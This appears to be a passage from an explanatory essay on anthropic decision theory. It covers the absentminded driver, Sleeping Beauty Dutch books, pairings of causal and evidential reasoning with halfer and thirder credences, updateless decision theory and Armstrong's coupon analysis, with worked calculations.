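A driver who follows this plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three, so a driver at an exit would naturally be 3/5 confident that it is the first. If the driver now makes a new plan for this exit and any later one, the best probability of continuing drops to 1/3. The only plan the driver would not want to change at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because the driver was already certain to reach an exit and still has the same preferences.

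The conflict disappears if the driver treats the decision at the other exit as fixed. Suppose that the other self continues with probability 2/3. Then the two actions are worth

$$\begin{aligned}\text{exit: } & \tfrac35\times 0+\tfrac25\times 4=\tfrac85\\ \text{continue: } & \tfrac35\left(\tfrac13\times 4+\tfrac23\times 1\right)+\tfrac25\times 1=\tfrac85\end{aligned}$$

Neither action is better, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this test. The test amounts to using causal decision theory with a thirder's credences.

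An evidential reasoner instead treats the choice of *p* as settling what happens at both exits. This works with a halfer's credences, under which each complete journey keeps the probability it had in the bar. The value of a choice of *p* is then 4*p* − 3*p*² again. The other two pairings miss the best plan:

| Credences | Decision theory | Probability of continuing | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
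| Thirder | Causal | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Halfer | Evidential | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Thirder | Evidential | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Halfer | Causal | 0.743 | 1.316 |

A causal thirder can still go wrong in other problems. According to Cooper and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 that a causal thirder can settle on a plan exactly when the plan's value has no upward slope in any direction. This is true at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill, so a causal thirder can settle on a plan that is worse than all the plans near it.

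In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the twins Dorothea and Theodora must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does, so Dorothea can model each of Theodora's decisions as running three simulations of Dorothea and usually following the majority. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder is 6/7 confident of being simulated. Dorothea's best policy is to stay silent with probability 0.88. A causal thirder may settle on that policy, but may also settle on always testifying or on the worst policy, staying silent with probability 0.36.

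An agent that compares whole policies won't get stuck on a worse policy just because small changes don't improve it, but the comparison can take a great deal of computation. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that even approximating the best plan is hard in general, so it studies conditions weaker than optimality.

### Bets against Sleeping Beauty

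A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock proposed one against halfers in 2004, which Conitzer (2015) sets out in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. A bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
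| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer considers every bet fair, and would accept them all if the odds were slightly better. A causal thirder refuses the bets on waking, because each has an expected value of 10/3 − 20/3, or about −3.3. An evidential halfer also refuses them, because she assumes that if the coin landed tails she will bet on both days, which makes her expected value (10 − 20)/2 = −5.

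Rachael Briggs generalised this result in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010). Causal thirders and evidential halfers both accept a bet exactly when

$$\sum_W P(W)\,N_W\,X_W>0$$

where *P*(*W*) is the probability of world *W* before the experiment, *N* is the number of wakings in it, and *X* is what the bet pays each time. A causal thirder includes *N* in her credences, and an evidential halfer includes it in the number of bets she expects to make. Briggs proved that anyone who bets in this way is safe from Dutch books.

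An evidential thirder counts *N* twice, once in her credence and once in her payoffs. On waking, she would accept a bet that wins 10 on tails and loses 30 on heads. She would win 20 over the two tails wakings, so she expects 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 30, or about 3.3. If she also took a fair bet on Sunday that wins 25 on heads and loses 25 on tails, she would lose 5 overall however the coin lands.

These results favour two pairings but don't decide between them, and each side can reject the other's decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* objects that the evidential calculation measures how welcome the news of betting would be, whereas a rational choice depends on what betting might cause. According to *Can rational choice guide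 us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), the philosopher Shaw designed a game where he argues that halfers choose correctly and thirders don't, whichever decision theory they use.

Conitzer built a different Dutch book to test evidential decision theory itself. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again with no memory of Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookmaker offers her one bet before the experiment and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

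| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| In a white or black room | −24 | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

In a white room, halfers and thirders agree that the second coin landed "opposite" with probability 2/3. A causal reasoner expects 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 from the bet and refuses. Because the two colours play identical roles, an evidential reasoner assumes that she would make the same choice in a black room, so she expects 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts, which completes the Dutch book.

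Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Seeing white walls rules out the world in which Monday is black and Tuesday grey, the only world where betting in a black room loses money. Beauty therefore counts the gains from betting in black rooms but not the losses. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, but Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable if her brain's decision-making doesn't depend on the colour. He also gives a version with two people who think alike and share a bank account, so the problem doesn't require amnesia.

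Before the experiment, Beauty would have decided to refuse the second bet, because if she always took it, she would win 18 or lose 24 with equal probability, for an expected loss of 3.

### Choosing the policy first

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory makes this advance view the standard for every choice. The agent picks the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

where *P*(*w*) is the probability of world *w* before any percepts arrive, and *U*(*w*, π) is the value of what happens in *w* if every run of the agent's program follows π. An updateless agent takes one box from a simulating predictor, continues past an exit with probability 2/3, and refuses Conitzer's second bet, all without asking which run it is.

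Economists use a similar shortcut. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies negotiations in which one party loses track of time, and proves that choosing a plan in advance leads to the same possible outcomes as choosing offer by offer. Treating the choice as a plan made in advance is convenient because it requires no assumption about what time the forgetful party thinks it is.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, by Stuart Armstrong, applies the updateless approach to Sleeping Beauty. Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks the highest price *x* at which she should buy it, and answers that this depends on what she values:

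| What Beauty values | Result after heads | Result after tails | She buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause that receives all the money, or the total welfare of her wakings | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her wakings | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |

With a fair coin, the expected value is 1 − 3*x*/2 in the first row and 1/2 − *x* in the second. The selfless Beauty bets like a thirder and the averaging Beauty bets like a halfer. Both use only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 and need no credence about what day it is.

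If Beauty averages over other people as well, her price rises. With ten others, she is indifferent when 2(1 − *x*)/12 equals *x*/11, so her price is about £0.65. As the population grows, her price approaches £2/3. Enlarging the reference class has a similar effect under the self-sampling assumption. Armstrong thinks an arbitrary choice of reference class corresponds to a choice about whom to care about.

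Selfish agents are harder to classify. Suppose the experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails. A person who values only their own body places no value on a heads world in which the other body exists instead, and buys at prices below £2/3. A person who would value whichever psychologically identical person existed after heads buys at prices below £1/2. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) shows that a Beauty with another possible goal, maximising the growth rate of her wealth, bets consistently before and during the experiment.

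The same approach makes the presumptuous philosopher's position more reasonable. If a theory predicts a trillion times as many people as its rival, and all of them will make the same bet on it, someone who values everyone's combined winnings should bet on it at extreme odds, because the bet would pay out so many times if the theory were true. They can do this without being nearly certain that the theory is true.

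When agents aren't identical, Armstrong relies on self-confirming links. These are assumptions about how two agents' decisions are related, and they come true if both agents believe them. "We will both decide alike" is often such an assumption. But agents with different interests may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and Armstrong leaves that negotiation problem unsolved.

### Objections to putting policy first

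A policy's entry for a history also governs runs that somebody has started with invented memories. Suppose driving on an empty road earns the robot 1 point. A saboteur starts 100 copies of its program with the same history and arranges for each to lose 0.1 points if it drives. The entry "drive" is then worth 1 − 100 × 0.1 = −9, so the real robot stops. Stopping may be right if the losses are real and the robot cares about them. The fair rule in infra-Bayesian physicalism would exclude most such copies so that the agent can trust its memory, but the agent then ignores how its choice affects the excluded copies.

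An updateless agent must still recognise the runs of its own program. Cooper and colleagues assume that it can. In their framework, a problem's description lists the things that depend on the agent's policy and includes a function that specifies how each one depends on it. They suggest that a chooser should perhaps treat any prediction that always matches its action as a copy of itself, even if the predictor never ran a simulation. Neal would not extend this to a predictor that uses statistics, however well it performed. A theory that refers only to "every run of the program" doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about what counts as a run.

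Cooper and colleagues show that a causal reasoner can often arrive at the best policy by adopting suitable credences about being a simulation, as long as the rest of the world responds smoothly to changes in the policy. A predictor that fills the box only if the chooser's probability of taking one box is at least 1/2 doesn't respond smoothly, and for some problems with jumps like this, no reasonable credences work. Even when the method works, it may require strange beliefs. For example, Dorothea is 6/7 confident that she is in a simulation, even though Theodora may simply be a person who thinks as Dorothea does.

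The remaining objection is that agents need to predict as well as choose. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* replies that asking Beauty for a prediction is ambiguous, because she could count her errors once per waking or once per experiment.

One can make the ambiguity exact by treating a forecast as another choice. Let Beauty announce a probability *q* for heads each time she wakes, with a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the coin landed heads and *q*² if it landed tails. If she wants the smallest expected total penalty, she minimises

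$$\tfrac12(1-q)^2+\tfrac12\times 2q^2$$

and announces 1/3. If she wants the smallest average penalty per waking within each experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and she announces 1/2.

An updateless agent can therefore make forecasts, but only after deciding how to count its errors. This seems acceptable for Beauty's coupon but is harder to accept in science, where two astronomers with the same data could report different probabilities for a theory because one adds up errors across observers and the other averages them.
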